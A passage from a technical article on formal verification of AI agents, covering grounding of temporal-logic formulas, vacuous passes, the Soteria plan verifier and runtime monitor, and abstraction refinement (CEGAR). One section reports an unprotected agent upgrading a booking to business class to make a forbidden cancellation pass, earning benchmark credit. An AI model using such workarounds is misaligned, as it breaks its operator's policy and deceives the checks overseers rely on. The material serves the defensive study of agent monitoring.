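A formula with perfect logical structure can still refer to the wrong things. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides translation into three steps. Given "Eventually pick up the package from room A", a system first replaces everything after "Eventually" with a placeholder, then translates the sentence into $\Diamond\,\mathit{prop}_1$. In the last step, which the paper calls grounding, it matches the placeholder to something the robot's software defines, here *pick_up(package1, roomA)*. Grounding concerns names, so it can succeed even if the labelling function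 later misjudges whether the robot picked up the package.

In their tests in a simulated warehouse, Lang2LTL, an earlier system, got the logical structure right in 100% of cases. Its score fell to 38.8% when the test also required every placeholder to refer to the right predicate and objects. The warehouse is difficult because people's words often differ from the software's names, as when an instruction mentions a "bookbag" and the software has only *backpack*.

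GinSign scored 95.0% on the same test. It first chooses a predicate from the system's list, which has five entries for the warehouse. The predicate determines what type of argument can follow, so GinSign chooses only among objects of that type. This prevents it from inventing a name or putting a location where an item belongs. It did worse in unfamiliar settings. When English and colleagues left the warehouse out of the training data, the F1 score for matching arguments, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 98% to 65%. GinSign also doesn't handle numbers, time limits or quantifiers, so it could not produce the airline formula.

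In the airline rule, the translator has to match "flown status" to the right tool and notice that *true* means the passenger has *not* flown. Writing *false* instead would reverse the rule, but the formula would still look plausible.

### Runs that must pass and runs that must fail

The simplest test of a formula is a set of short runs whose correct verdicts people have decided in advance. For the airline rule, with two reservations A and B, the set might look like this:

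| Run | Under the written policy | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Check A: true. Cancel A. | Allowed | Pass |
| Cancel A, which the passenger has partly flown. | Forbidden | Violation |
| Check A: false. Cancel A. | Forbidden | Violation |
| Check B: true. Cancel A, partly flown. | Forbidden | Violation |
| Cancel A, partly flown. Check A: false. | Forbidden | Violation |
| Look up A, which departs next month. Cancel A. | Allowed | Violation |
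| Check A: true. A's first flight departs. Cancel A. | Forbidden | Pass |

The forbidden runs need to be close to permitted ones. For example, if the translator forgot to compare reservation numbers, the formula would permit a run that checks reservation B and then cancels reservation A. A test set whose forbidden runs all lack a check would not detect that mistake.

In the last two rows, the policy and the formula disagree. The airline may decide to require an explicit check even when the dates are obvious, and change the written policy to match. The stale check needs a time limit, which requires timestamps in the trace.

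### Vacuous passes

The airline formula holds on any run that contains no cancellation. Such a pass is vacuous, meaning the rule holds only because its trigger never occurs. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, cite hardware engineers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when they first verified a new design. Those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

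Suppose the airline's software logs cancellations as `cancel_reservation`, but an engineer copies the shorter name `cancel_resv` from a document into the formula. Because the monitor matches names exactly, it never finds a logged call with the shorter name. It therefore reports no violations, even when the agent cancels a trip that the passenger has already partly flown.

To detect this, the engineer replaces everything after the trigger with "false":

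$$\forall c:\mathit{cancel\_resv}.\;\mathit{false}$$

This stricter formula forbids cancellations. If the test runs satisfy it too, the requirement to check flown status had no effect on the original pass. Ball and Kupferman's general method is to replace each part of a formula, one at a time, with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and see whether the tests still pass. If they do, either there are too few tests or that part can never affect the result in this system. The engineer can tell which by adding a run that certainly contains a cancellation. In this example the stricter formula still passes with that run added, so the fault is in the name the formula uses for a cancellation.

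The positive counterpart is a run that satisfies the rule and also contains the trigger, such as the first row of the table above. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls this an interesting witness.

Commercial model checkers routinely look for vacuous passes, in which a rule passes only because its trigger never occurred. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, most of this software relies on handwritten checks that don't look for vacuous passes, and the error recurs unnoticed. Logging how often each rule's trigger occurred would reveal many cases with little extra work.

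Not every vacuous pass needs fixing. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. To stop an agent from emptying a table, one of Soteria's formulas requires every database query containing "DELETE" to also contain "WHERE". If the agent never deletes anything, the formula passes vacuously and nothing is wrong.

Some specifications are vacuous in every system, so their writers can find the fault before a system exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that a specification has this fault exactly when it has a simpler equivalent. Soteria's 24 airline formulas, taken together, are an example, because one of them requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it and the flown-status formula already requires that lookup. Deleting the redundant formula would not change what the set requires, so the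 number of formulas is a poor measure of how much of a policy they cover.

### Reviewing the policy clause by clause

Tests of individual formulas can't show that a rule is missing. Ball and Kupferman write that how to check a specification for completeness is unclear, and that the designer has probably overlooked whatever it omits. A practical substitute is to go through the written policy and find the formula for each clause. Soteria's developers did this for every rule that governs changes to stored data and can be checked from a trace of tool calls.

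Finding a formula for each clause is not enough, because the formula may cover only part of the clause. Comparing Soteria's published airline formulas with the policy gives these examples:

| Written rule | Soteria's formula | What the formulas still allow |
|---|---|---|
| If the passenger has flown part of the trip, transfer the customer | A successful check must precede a cancellation | Ending the conversation without a transfer |
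| An insured customer may cancel for a reason the insurance covers | Any insured booking qualifies | Cancelling an insured booking for any reason |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount must equal one or the other | Paying $100 per passenger for a delay |
| Get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking | None | Changing a booking without asking |

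The insurance gap was avoidable. The cancellation tool takes the reason as an argument, and a sample plan in the same paper tests whether the reason is health or weather, but the formula omits that test.

The missing confirmation has a different cause. Soteria's traces contain tool calls, with their arguments and results, but not the conversation, so no formula over them can require a "yes" from the customer. The coverage review excluded such rules from the start. If the traces included the user's messages, as those of Kekatos and colleagues do, a formula could express the rule, but something would then have to judge whether a message amounts to consent.

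Even a corrected insurance formula would depend on what the customer says. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which a customer wants to cancel a booking made by accident, a reason the policy doesn't cover, and rewords the reason as a "change of plans". A formula can compare the stated reason with a list but can't establish that the reason is true.

### Soteria's plans and monitor

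In Soteria, a language model drafts two kinds of specification from the written policy and the tool descriptions. Policy formulas, such as the flown-status rule, constrain sequences of calls. Tool contracts constrain single calls, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number in the result. People then validate the drafts, write missing formulas by hand and do the coverage review. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

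When a request arrives, a language model writes a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan resembles a flowchart. Each step makes at most one call, and conditions on earlier results determine the next step. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy formulas.

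In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates the age of the booking and cancels if it is under 24 hours old. Dafny rejects the plan because it can cancel without checking whether the flight has already been flown. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. It can also reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 airline plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

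The agent can depart from its plan, so a monitor also blocks any call that would violate a formula or a tool's precondition. The agent then consults the plan for an alternative. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking the write would not enforce such a rule, so Soteria verifies that the plan includes the later action and checks again at the end of the task.

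He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline benchmark, 114 from a similar retail benchmark and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves files, documents and other software. They compared it with an unprotected agent and three existing safeguards. They report 100% conformance for Soteria, meaning no violations with any model. The best result for any alternative was 93%.

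For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the share of tasks completed was:

| Benchmark | Unprotected agent, all completed tasks | Unprotected agent, completed without a violation | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The airline and retail results are strong evidence that plans help agents finish tasks. Without a plan, the same model often collected all the information it needed for a retail exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. However, planning adds to the cost of a task, with the average airline task costing $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without protection.

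On Toolathlon, the unprotected agent completed more tasks than Soteria did. Soteria leads only if a completed task with a rule violation counts as a failure, so how much its lead matters depends on how much the rules matter. One rule requires the agent to list the workspace directory before writing any file, and an agent that skips this step may do no harm.

Soteria's advantage is less certain with smaller models. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. On average, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec, an existing safeguard, completed 48.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

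### What 100% conformance measures

Conformance means that a run satisfied the formulas and the tool contracts. Soteria's monitor blocks calls that would break them, so a perfect conformance score mainly shows that the monitor works. In airline tests with parts of the system removed, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 12 with verified plans and sub-plans. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero.

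The score therefore cannot show that a rule was badly formalised or that tool calls cannot express it. An agent could still score 100% while paying $100 per passenger for every delay and changing bookings without asking. The developers' earlier review also missed some errors, since He and colleagues report correcting some formulas and adding others while auditing the results.

In one of their airline runs, for example, a customer asked an unprotected agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which makes a booking eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database was as expected. He and colleagues count the run as a violation because the agent skipped the required checks, and they describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit.

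However, Soteria's formulas do not forbid the workaround. The eligibility formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. If the agent had checked flown status and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, its cancellation would have satisfied both cancellation formulas. Someone would have to compare the run with the written policy to notice the problem.

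## What a pass or a failure on an abstract model proves

Soteria's monitor checks only the runs that happen, whereas a model checker can cover every run, though usually only of an abstract model. What a pass or failure implies about the real system depends on how the modeller built the abstract model and on whether the rule is about every run or about what some run can do.

### Existential abstraction

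An abstraction function *h* assigns each real state to an abstract state, but it does not settle which steps the abstract model allows. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, use existential abstraction. Under this definition, abstract state *a* can step to abstract state *b* if at least one real state in *a* can step to at least one real state in *b*:

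$$\hat R(a,b) \iff \exists s\,\exists t\;\bigl(h(s)=a \,\wedge\, h(t)=b \,\wedge\, R(s,t)\bigr)$$

Here $R(s,t)$ means that the real system can go from *s* to *t*, and $\hat R$ is the same relation in the abstract model. Likewise, an abstract state is initial if any real state in it is initial.

The taxiway model has a step from "edge" to "off" because an aircraft 7.5 metres out can slide off. An aircraft that has only just entered "edge" cannot, so the model's path from "centre" to "edge" to "off" is spurious.

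Clarke and colleagues give a smaller example, a US traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Their abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", which produces these steps:

| Abstract step | Real step behind it |
|---|---|
| red → go | red → green |
| go → go | green → yellow |
| go → red | yellow → red |

The real light satisfies the rule that red always returns, $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{red}$, but the abstract model violates it because it contains the endless path red, go, go, go. The real light goes from green to yellow once per cycle. In the abstract model, that step becomes a step from "go" to "go", which can repeat forever. We can still use the model to prove other rules, for example that red never follows red directly, since the only step out of red leads to "go".

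Even existential abstraction can take too much computation for a large system, since its definition refers to every real step. Tools therefore often simplify each component separately and then combine the results, which adds more steps to the model. In another example from Clarke and colleagues, a car may drive only on green. If the tool simplifies the light and the car before combining them, the model can reach a state in which the light is red and the car is driving. If it combines them first, the model can't reach that state. Simplifying components separately therefore causes more false alarms, but it can't cause a false pass.

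### Why a pass carries over

The reason is a relation called simulation. An abstract model simulates a real system if every real state has an abstract counterpart that meets two conditions:

- The counterpart has the same labels as the real state, for all the predicates that the abstract model uses.
- Whenever the real state can step to a state *t*, the counterpart can step to a counterpart of *t*.

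Every initial real state also needs a counterpart among the abstract model's initial states. In existential abstraction, the counterpart of *s* is $h(s)$, and the condition on steps holds by construction. Adding steps to the abstract model cannot violate that condition.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved the preservation theorem that makes abstract models useful. If $\hat M$ is such an abstract model of the real system *M*, and φ is a rule about all runs, then:

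$$\hat M \models \varphi \;\Longrightarrow\; M \models \varphi$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In outline, the proof takes any run of the real system, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and replaces each state with its counterpart. The result, $h(s_0), h(s_1), h(s_2), \ldots$, is a run of the abstract model, because the abstract model can match every real step. The rule holds on all abstract runs, including this one. The two runs have the same labels at every step, so the rule also holds on the real run. The full proof goes through the formula piece by piece, from predicates up to temporal operators.

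The theorem can reduce a problem with infinitely many states to one with only a few. *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification*, by Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech, describes a system that counts active readers and writers, and has infinitely many states because there can be any number of readers. A reader may start only if no writer is active, and a writer only if nobody is. The property to prove is that readers and writers are never active together. If the abstraction records only whether each count is zero, there are four abstract states. No step from the other three leads to the state where both counts are above zero, so the property holds however many readers there are.

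Clarke, Grumberg and Long applied the theorem to a hardware multiplier that was impractical to check directly. They replaced several numbers in the multiplier with their remainders after division by a number *m*. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so checking the abstract model still showed whether the output had the right remainder. They repeated the check for several values of *m*, chosen so that the remainders together determine the product. They had to keep one factor in full because the circuit uses its individual bits.

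Clarke, Grumberg and Long's rule accepted either the right product or an overflow signal, so a multiplier that always signalled overflow would have passed. To exclude that case, they built a second abstraction of the same circuit that kept only how many binary digits each number needs, which is usually enough to tell whether a product will overflow. They used these two coarse models, each suited to one rule, in place of a detailed model that nobody could check.

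### Merged states must agree on the rule's predicates

The theorem depends on the labels as well as the steps. Clarke and colleagues call an abstraction function "appropriate" for a rule if merged states agree on every predicate in that rule:

$$h(s)=h(t) \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigl(s \models p \iff t \models p\bigr) \quad\text{for every predicate } p \text{ in } \varphi$$

Without this condition, an abstract model can pass a rule that the real system breaks. Suppose the "edge" band ran from 4 to 9 metres, while the rule still required the aircraft to stay within 8. Under Clarke and colleagues' definition, an abstract state gets every label that any of its real states has. An aircraft 5 metres out is within 8 metres, so "edge" would get the label "within 8 metres". The rule would pass in a model whose aircraft reaches "edge" but never "off", even if the real aircraft is sometimes 8.5 metres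 out.

Whether an abstraction is appropriate therefore depends on the rule. Bands that end at 4 and 8 metres suit the 8-metre rule, but not the 1.5-metre limit that Boeing wanted, because "centre" would include both an aircraft 1 metre out and one 3 metres out. Similarly, a model of the paying agent that recorded only whether the agent had called `get_transactions` could not support the known-payee rule, because it would merge histories that showed the payee with histories that did not.

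An appropriate abstraction can still produce false alarms. The traffic-light abstraction produces one, even though it is appropriate because red is the only predicate in the rule and has a state to itself. The appropriateness condition also assumes that the real states are labelled correctly, and a camera or a language model may label them wrongly.

### Rules about what is possible

Some rules require that a run exists, such as a rule that users can always cancel a pending payment. Suppose a model uses one state, "pending", for both payments waiting in a queue and payments the bank has already sent. Users can cancel the queued payments, so existential abstraction adds a step from "pending" to "cancelled", and the rule passes even though nobody can cancel a payment that the bank has sent.

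The preservation theorem excludes such rules because the abstraction adds runs, and the run that satisfies the rule may be one of those added. Clarke, Grumberg and Long point out that this affects proofs that a system never gets stuck. Their remedy is to prove the stronger rule that the system makes progress on every run. In a footnote, one of them says he prefers this goal anyway, because he would rather have a system that will do something useful than one that might.

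If such a rule fails on the abstract model, it also fails on the real system. Every real path has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if no abstract path leads from "sent" to "cancelled", no real path does either.

### Under-approximation and the answer "unknown"

An under-approximation leaves out behaviour instead of adding it, so every run of the abstract model is a run of the real system. It gives reliable answers exactly where an over-approximation does not:

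| Result on the abstract model | With an over-approximation | With an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| "Every run does X" passes | True of the real system | No conclusion |
| "Every run does X" fails | No conclusion | The violation is real |
| "Some run does X" passes | No conclusion | True of the real system |
| "Some run does X" fails | No real run does X | No conclusion |

Doshi and colleagues checked only runs up to a fixed length in their model of the calendar agent, which is a form of under-approximation. The leak they found is a genuine run of that model. They found no leak after adding the rules, but a longer run might still leak.

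A single model can hold both kinds of information if it has two kinds of step. A may-step from *a* to *b* exists if some real state in *a* can step into *b*, as in existential abstraction. A must-step exists if every real state in *a* can step into *b*. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives the resulting definition for the rule that φ holds after the next step, whichever step that is:

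$$[\text{next } \varphi](a) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true after every may-step from } a \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is false after some must-step from } a \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the traffic-light model, the step from red to "go" is a must-step. The steps from "go" to itself and from "go" to red are only may-steps, because yellow cannot step into "go" and green cannot step to red. The rule that red always returns is now "unknown" instead of false. The checker can't prove it, because may-steps allow an endless "go" path, and can't refute it, because no path of must-steps breaks it. The rule that red is always followed by red is definitely false, because a must-step leads from red to "go".

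For rules about what is possible, the two kinds of step swap roles, so must-steps prove these rules and may-steps refute them (*Abstract Model Repair*, 2015). *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to rules about what agents can achieve by following a strategy, and proves that a "true" or "false" result on the abstract model still holds for the real system.

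An "unknown" result from checking an abstract model means that the abstraction has discarded something the rule depends on. Waiting will not resolve it, though waiting may resolve an "inconclusive" result from a runtime monitor. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) describes an "unknown" result as a sign that the model should be less abstract.

Must-steps are hard to establish for a learned agent. A must-step from "invoice read" to "invoice paid" requires that the agent can pay after reading any invoice in that group, whatever its wording. Someone who knows nothing about an agent can build a correct three-valued model by including every may-step and no must-steps, but checking that model will return "unknown" for almost every useful question.

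### Abstractions in which failures also carry over

Ranzato and Tapparo, in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, study abstractions that give the right answer in both directions. An abstract model strongly preserves a language of rules if, for every rule φ in the language:

$$h(s) \models \varphi \iff s \models \varphi$$

Every failure in a strongly preserving model is real, but the condition for strong preservation is strict. For CTL, a common logic that covers both "every run" and "some run", the abstraction may merge two states only if they are bisimilar, meaning that they have the same labels and each can match any step of the other with a step to a bisimilar state. Green and yellow are not bisimilar, because yellow can step to red and green cannot. A strongly preserving model of the traffic light for CTL therefore needs all three colours, so it is no smaller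 than the original.

A less expressive language allows more states to be merged. Ranzato and Tapparo proved that for any language and any system there is a most abstract description that strongly preserves the language. It consists of the sets of real states in which each rule of the language holds, together with all intersections of those sets. An abstraction strongly preserves the language exactly when it can represent all of these sets without loss. Any abstraction that doesn't strongly preserve the language therefore has a least refinement that does.

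This description need not be a model with states and steps. Ranzato and Tapparo show this with a British traffic light, which cycles through red, red-and-yellow, green and yellow. The first two colours mean "stop" and the others "go". Their language can express only "stop", "go", and what must hold two steps later. Two steps after either "stop" colour, the light shows a "go" colour, and two steps after either "go" colour, it shows a "stop" colour. Two groups of colours are therefore enough to check every property the language can express.

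However, no choice of steps between the two groups gives the right answers. The model needs steps from "stop" to "go" and from "go" to "stop", because otherwise one group could never reach the other. With only these, two steps from "stop" lead back to "stop", which is wrong. Adding a step from "stop" to itself allows the path stop, stop, stop, which is also wrong. Splitting one of the groups does not help. The model can instead store the answers directly, in a table that lists which group of colours follows which after two steps.

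A least refinement may exist and still be impractical. Constructing it from the definition requires the set of real states in which each rule holds, which is what the checker was meant to compute. The refinement can also be nearly as large as the real system. On the taxiway, an aircraft 7.5 metres out can slide off at the next step and one 5 metres out cannot, so a model that strongly preserves CTL has to separate them. It then has to separate positions that can lead to the sloping ground in one step from those that need two, and so on. With a continuous range of positions, this splitting may never end. Clarke, Grumberg and Long report that, in their experience, exact abstractions allow very little simplification and so are "not very useful for reducing the complexity of verification". Most tools instead accept false alarms and refine the model when one occurs.

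### Abstracting an agent's actions

The abstractions so far merge states, but each abstract step still stands for one real step. A description of an agent often merges actions as well, so that "deliver the parcel" stands for a series of smaller actions. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) shows when such a description is reliable, using the situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and their effects.

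Their framework has a high-level theory, a low-level theory and a refinement mapping between them. The mapping turns each high-level action into a small program of low-level actions, and each high-level predicate into a low-level formula. In their example, a courier takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| take a route | take one road, then another |
| deliver | unload, then get a signature |
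| delivered | unloaded and signed for |
| priority shipment | bad weather or express shipment |

A theory that leaves facts open can describe several possible worlds. The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every world the low-level theory allows has a matching high-level world. In matching worlds, the high-level predicates have the same truth values, and a high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run. If the high-level theory implies that a plan works, such as the courier's plan to take route A, then route C, and deliver, the low-level theory implies that some detailed version of that plan works. A planner that knows all the low-level facts can work out the details of each action in turn without having to backtrack.

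This is a guarantee about what the agent can do, which existential abstraction does not provide. It holds because matching worlds must agree on which actions are possible, so the high-level theory can't contain a step that exists only because states were merged. Where the theory lacks information, it allows more possible worlds.

An abstraction is complete if every high-level world also has a low-level match. The courier abstraction is incomplete because its high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority, and so allows a world in which the courier takes route B, which is closed to priority shipments. No low-level world matches that one, because the low-level theory implies that the shipment is express and therefore has priority. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of the routes to the high-level theory makes the abstraction complete. A planner can then find every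 high-level plan that works, whereas it may miss some if the theory is only sound.

A sound abstraction also requires every way of carrying out an action to have the same high-level effects. If the courier could "deliver" either with or without a signature, "delivered" would be true after one and false after the other. An abstraction of a language-model agent would likewise be unsound if its high-level theory had a predicate for filed receipts and the agent only sometimes filed one when carrying out "pay the invoice". Verifying soundness also requires a low-level theory precise enough to prove when each program can run and what it changes. Planning problems usually come with such a theory, but language-model agents do not.

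### Abstractions written by language models

Writing a good abstraction by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using language models to do it. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed planning problem and a purpose in plain English, such as ignoring the difference between kinds of accommodation. The model's task was to write an abstract version, for example by merging "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into "book accommodation". Human experts then scored how many of the necessary changes it had made. The table shows the range of average scores across the examples of each kind. Where the experiment compared two prompting methods, the table uses the better one.

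| Kind of abstraction | Examples | Necessary changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a detail, such as a room's view | 10 | 97–100% |
| Merging alternative actions | 8 | 87–100% |
| Merging a sequence of actions | 11 | 48–100% |
| Merging alternative sequences | 6 | 44–70% |

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at writing the predicates to go with them. Most mistakes in the hardest group involved predicates that should have combined several detailed ones. These mistakes matter for specifications because a rule can refer only to the predicates the abstraction provides. The experts compared each answer with a sound abstraction written by hand, but nobody formally verified that the answers were sound. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

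Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, added automatic checks. Their task is generalised planning, finding one plan that solves a family of problems. In one family, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The abstraction keeps only the number of balls still to deliver and three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is holding a ball, whether it is in a room with a ball to collect, and whether it is in the target room of a ball it holds.

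A program solves the abstract problem, translates the solution into detailed actions, and tries it on sample problems. If any stage fails, the language model receives the error and revises the abstraction. With this feedback, some models produced useful abstractions in most of the seven problem families tested. But the checks cover only the sample problems, so an abstraction that passes them may still be unsound for other problems in the same family.

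Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, note that automatic proofs of soundness had succeeded only in simple cases, such as deliveries with a single vehicle. They had GPT-5.6-Sol write a general plan without the abstraction, as a program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that the plan solves every problem in a family of problems. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false guarantee. This worked for 12 of 13 families.

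If a language model can write a proof about the detailed system, a coarse model may no longer be necessary to make the problem manageable. But Stein and colleagues started from exact descriptions of every action, and a person had to state which problems belong to each family. In one family, a man walks a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten one nut. All the usable spanners lie along that path. If a real path forked, with a spanner on each branch, the man could miss one he needs, and the proof would not apply.

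## Refining the abstraction after a false alarm

When a rule fails on an over-approximation, the violation may be real or may exist only in the model. Clarke and colleagues automated the work of finding out which, and of repairing the model after a false alarm. Their method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. It starts with a coarse model and adds detail only when a false alarm shows that something is missing:

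1. Build an abstract model from a few predicates.
2. Check the rule on that model. If it passes, stop, because the preservation theorem carries the result over to the real system.
3. If the rule fails, replay the counterexample on the real system. If a real run can follow it to the end, stop and report the violation.
4. Otherwise, find the abstract state where the replay gets stuck, split it, and go back to step 2.

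### A payment program with six million states

Suppose the company puts a small program between its paying agent and the bank. The variable *p* is the payee to be paid, numbered from 1 to 1000. The variable *a* is the approved payee, from 0 to 1000, where 0 means that nobody has approval. The variable *ok* is true or false. The program has three locations:

- At "start", it sets *ok* to true if *a* = *p* and to false otherwise, then moves to "checked".
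- At "checked", it pays *p* and moves to "paid" if *ok* is true. If *ok* is false, it stays at "checked".
- At "paid", it has finished.

The rule is that whenever payment has occurred, the payee was the approved one:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{paid} \rightarrow a = p)$$

There are 3 × 1,001 × 1,000 × 2 = 6,006,000 real states. A computer could go through them all, but with ten-digit account numbers there would be about 6 × 10²⁰.

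The rule mentions only the location and whether *a* = *p*, so the first abstract model tracks only those. It has six states, however long the account numbers are. The rule fails on it, with this counterexample:

start, *a* ≠ *p* → checked, *a* ≠ *p* → paid, *a* ≠ *p*

The last step is in the model because the group "checked, *a* ≠ *p*" includes states such as *a* = 5, *p* = 7, *ok* = true. The program can never reach that state, but it would pay from it, so existential abstraction includes the step.

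To replay the counterexample, the checker keeps track of every real state that the program could be in at each point. If the abstract states are $\hat s_1, \ldots, \hat s_n$, it computes:

$$S_1 = h^{-1}(\hat s_1) \cap I, \qquad S_i = \mathit{Img}(S_{i-1}) \cap h^{-1}(\hat s_i)$$

Here *I* is the set of initial states, $h^{-1}(\hat s_i)$ is the set of real states in the group $\hat s_i$, and $\mathit{Img}(S)$ is the set of states that the program can reach from *S* in one step. The counterexample is real if none of these sets is empty. For the payment program they are:

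| Abstract state | Real states the program could be in | Number |
|---|---|---|
| start, *a* ≠ *p* | all in the group, with *ok* true or false | 2,000,000 |
| checked, *a* ≠ *p* | only those with *ok* = false | 1,000,000 |
| paid, *a* ≠ *p* | none | 0 |

The replay gets stuck at "checked, *a* ≠ *p*", which Clarke and colleagues call the failure state. It contains two kinds of real state:

- The million states with *ok* = false are **dead-end states**. The program can reach them by following the counterexample, but it can't take the next step from them.
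- The million states with *ok* = true are **bad states**. They have the next step, but the program can't reach them by following the counterexample.

The false alarm arose because the model grouped the two kinds together. To remove it, the abstraction has to separate them, and the predicate *ok* does this exactly. Adding *ok* doubles the model to twelve states. Now a run that starts with *a* ≠ *p* can only go to "checked, *a* ≠ *p*, *ok* false", and no step leads from there to "paid". The model still contains a step from "checked, *a* ≠ *p*, *ok* true" to a forbidden payment, but that state can't be reached from any initial state. The rule therefore passes, and the proof covers all 6,006,000 real states.

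Clarke and colleagues' tool would have avoided this false alarm. Its first model includes every predicate in the rule and every condition the program branches on, so it would have tracked *ok* from the start.

If the program has a real fault, the replay succeeds. Suppose a new email can change *p* after the program has set *ok*. The twelve-state model then has a path from "checked, *a* = *p*, *ok* true" to "checked, *a* ≠ *p*, *ok* true" and then to a forbidden payment. In the replay, with *a* = 7 and *p* = 7, the program sets *ok* to true, the email changes *p* to 9, and the program pays payee 9. No refinement can remove this counterexample, so somebody has to fix the program.

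Some counterexamples never end, such as the traffic light that stays on "go" forever. Clarke and colleagues proved that the checker only needs to replay the repeating part a limited number of times, one more than the number of real states in its smallest group. If a real run lasts that long, it must visit some state twice, so it can repeat forever. "Go" contains two colours, so three visits are enough, and the replay fails on the third because yellow turns to red.

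### The smallest sufficient split

A failure state can also contain **irrelevant states**, which the program can't reach by following the counterexample and from which it can't take the next step. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve numbered states in four groups of three, which the counterexample passes through in order. In the third group, which contains states 7, 8 and 9, the program can reach only state 9, and only state 7 has a step to the fourth group. State 9 is therefore a dead-end state, state 7 is bad and state 8 is irrelevant. The refinement must separate 9 from 7, but it can put 8 with either.

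This freedom makes the best split hard to find. Every extra group makes the next check slower, so the ideal refinement is the coarsest one that separates the dead-end states from the bad ones. Their method refines one variable or small cluster of variables at a time by dividing its values into groups. Suppose a variable has the values 1, 2 and 3. If changing 1 to 3 can turn a dead-end state into a bad one, 1 and 3 must be in different groups. If every state with the value 2 is irrelevant, 2 can join either group. With many values and several variables, each such decision limits the others.

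Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. They showed that a fast method would also solve the known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into as few groups as possible so that every two nodes in the same group are linked.

When there are no irrelevant states, there is a single coarsest refinement, and a fast algorithm finds it. The algorithm keeps two values of a variable together if swapping one for the other never turns a dead-end state into a bad one, or the reverse. The payment program has no irrelevant states, and swapping true and false in *ok* always turns one kind of state into the other, so the algorithm separates those two values and leaves the other variables unchanged.

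When there are irrelevant states, the tool treats them as bad and runs the same algorithm. The result may have more groups than necessary, but it still removes the false alarm. The NP-hardness can therefore make the model larger without making the answer incorrect.

### Where new predicates come from

In the payment program, the missing predicate was already a variable. Often the tool has to construct the predicate, such as a relation between two variables. The usual framework for this is predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saidi introduced in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*. Each abstract state is defined by which predicates in a list are true, so *k* predicates give at most $2^k$ abstract states, even if the real system has infinitely many states. To find the possible next states, a theorem prover tries to prove that each predicate must be true or must be false after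 the step. If it can prove neither, the model allows both.

Graf and Saidi's method takes the list of predicates as given. To extend the list automatically, a tool can examine why a false counterexample is impossible. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, demonstrate this on a program that uses a lock, a marker that stops two parts of a system from using the same resource at once. The program must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. It runs this loop:

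1. Acquire the lock and copy the variable *new* into *old*.
2. Either do nothing, or release the lock and add 1 to *new*.
3. If *new* and *old* differ, go back to the beginning. Otherwise, leave the loop and release the lock.

The program is correct because *new* still equals *old* only if the program skipped the release in the middle. A model that tracks only whether the program holds the lock can't represent this connection, so it produces a counterexample in which the program releases the lock, leaves the loop and releases the lock again.

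The tool works backwards from the violation, calculating what must be true at each earlier point for the path to continue. The program leaves the loop only if *new* = *old*. This requires *new* + 1 = *old* before the program adds 1 to *new*, and *new* + 1 = *new* before it copies *new* into *old*, which is impossible. The theorem prover's proof of this contradiction uses the relation between *new* and *old*, so the tool adds the predicate *new* = *old*, which removes the counterexample.

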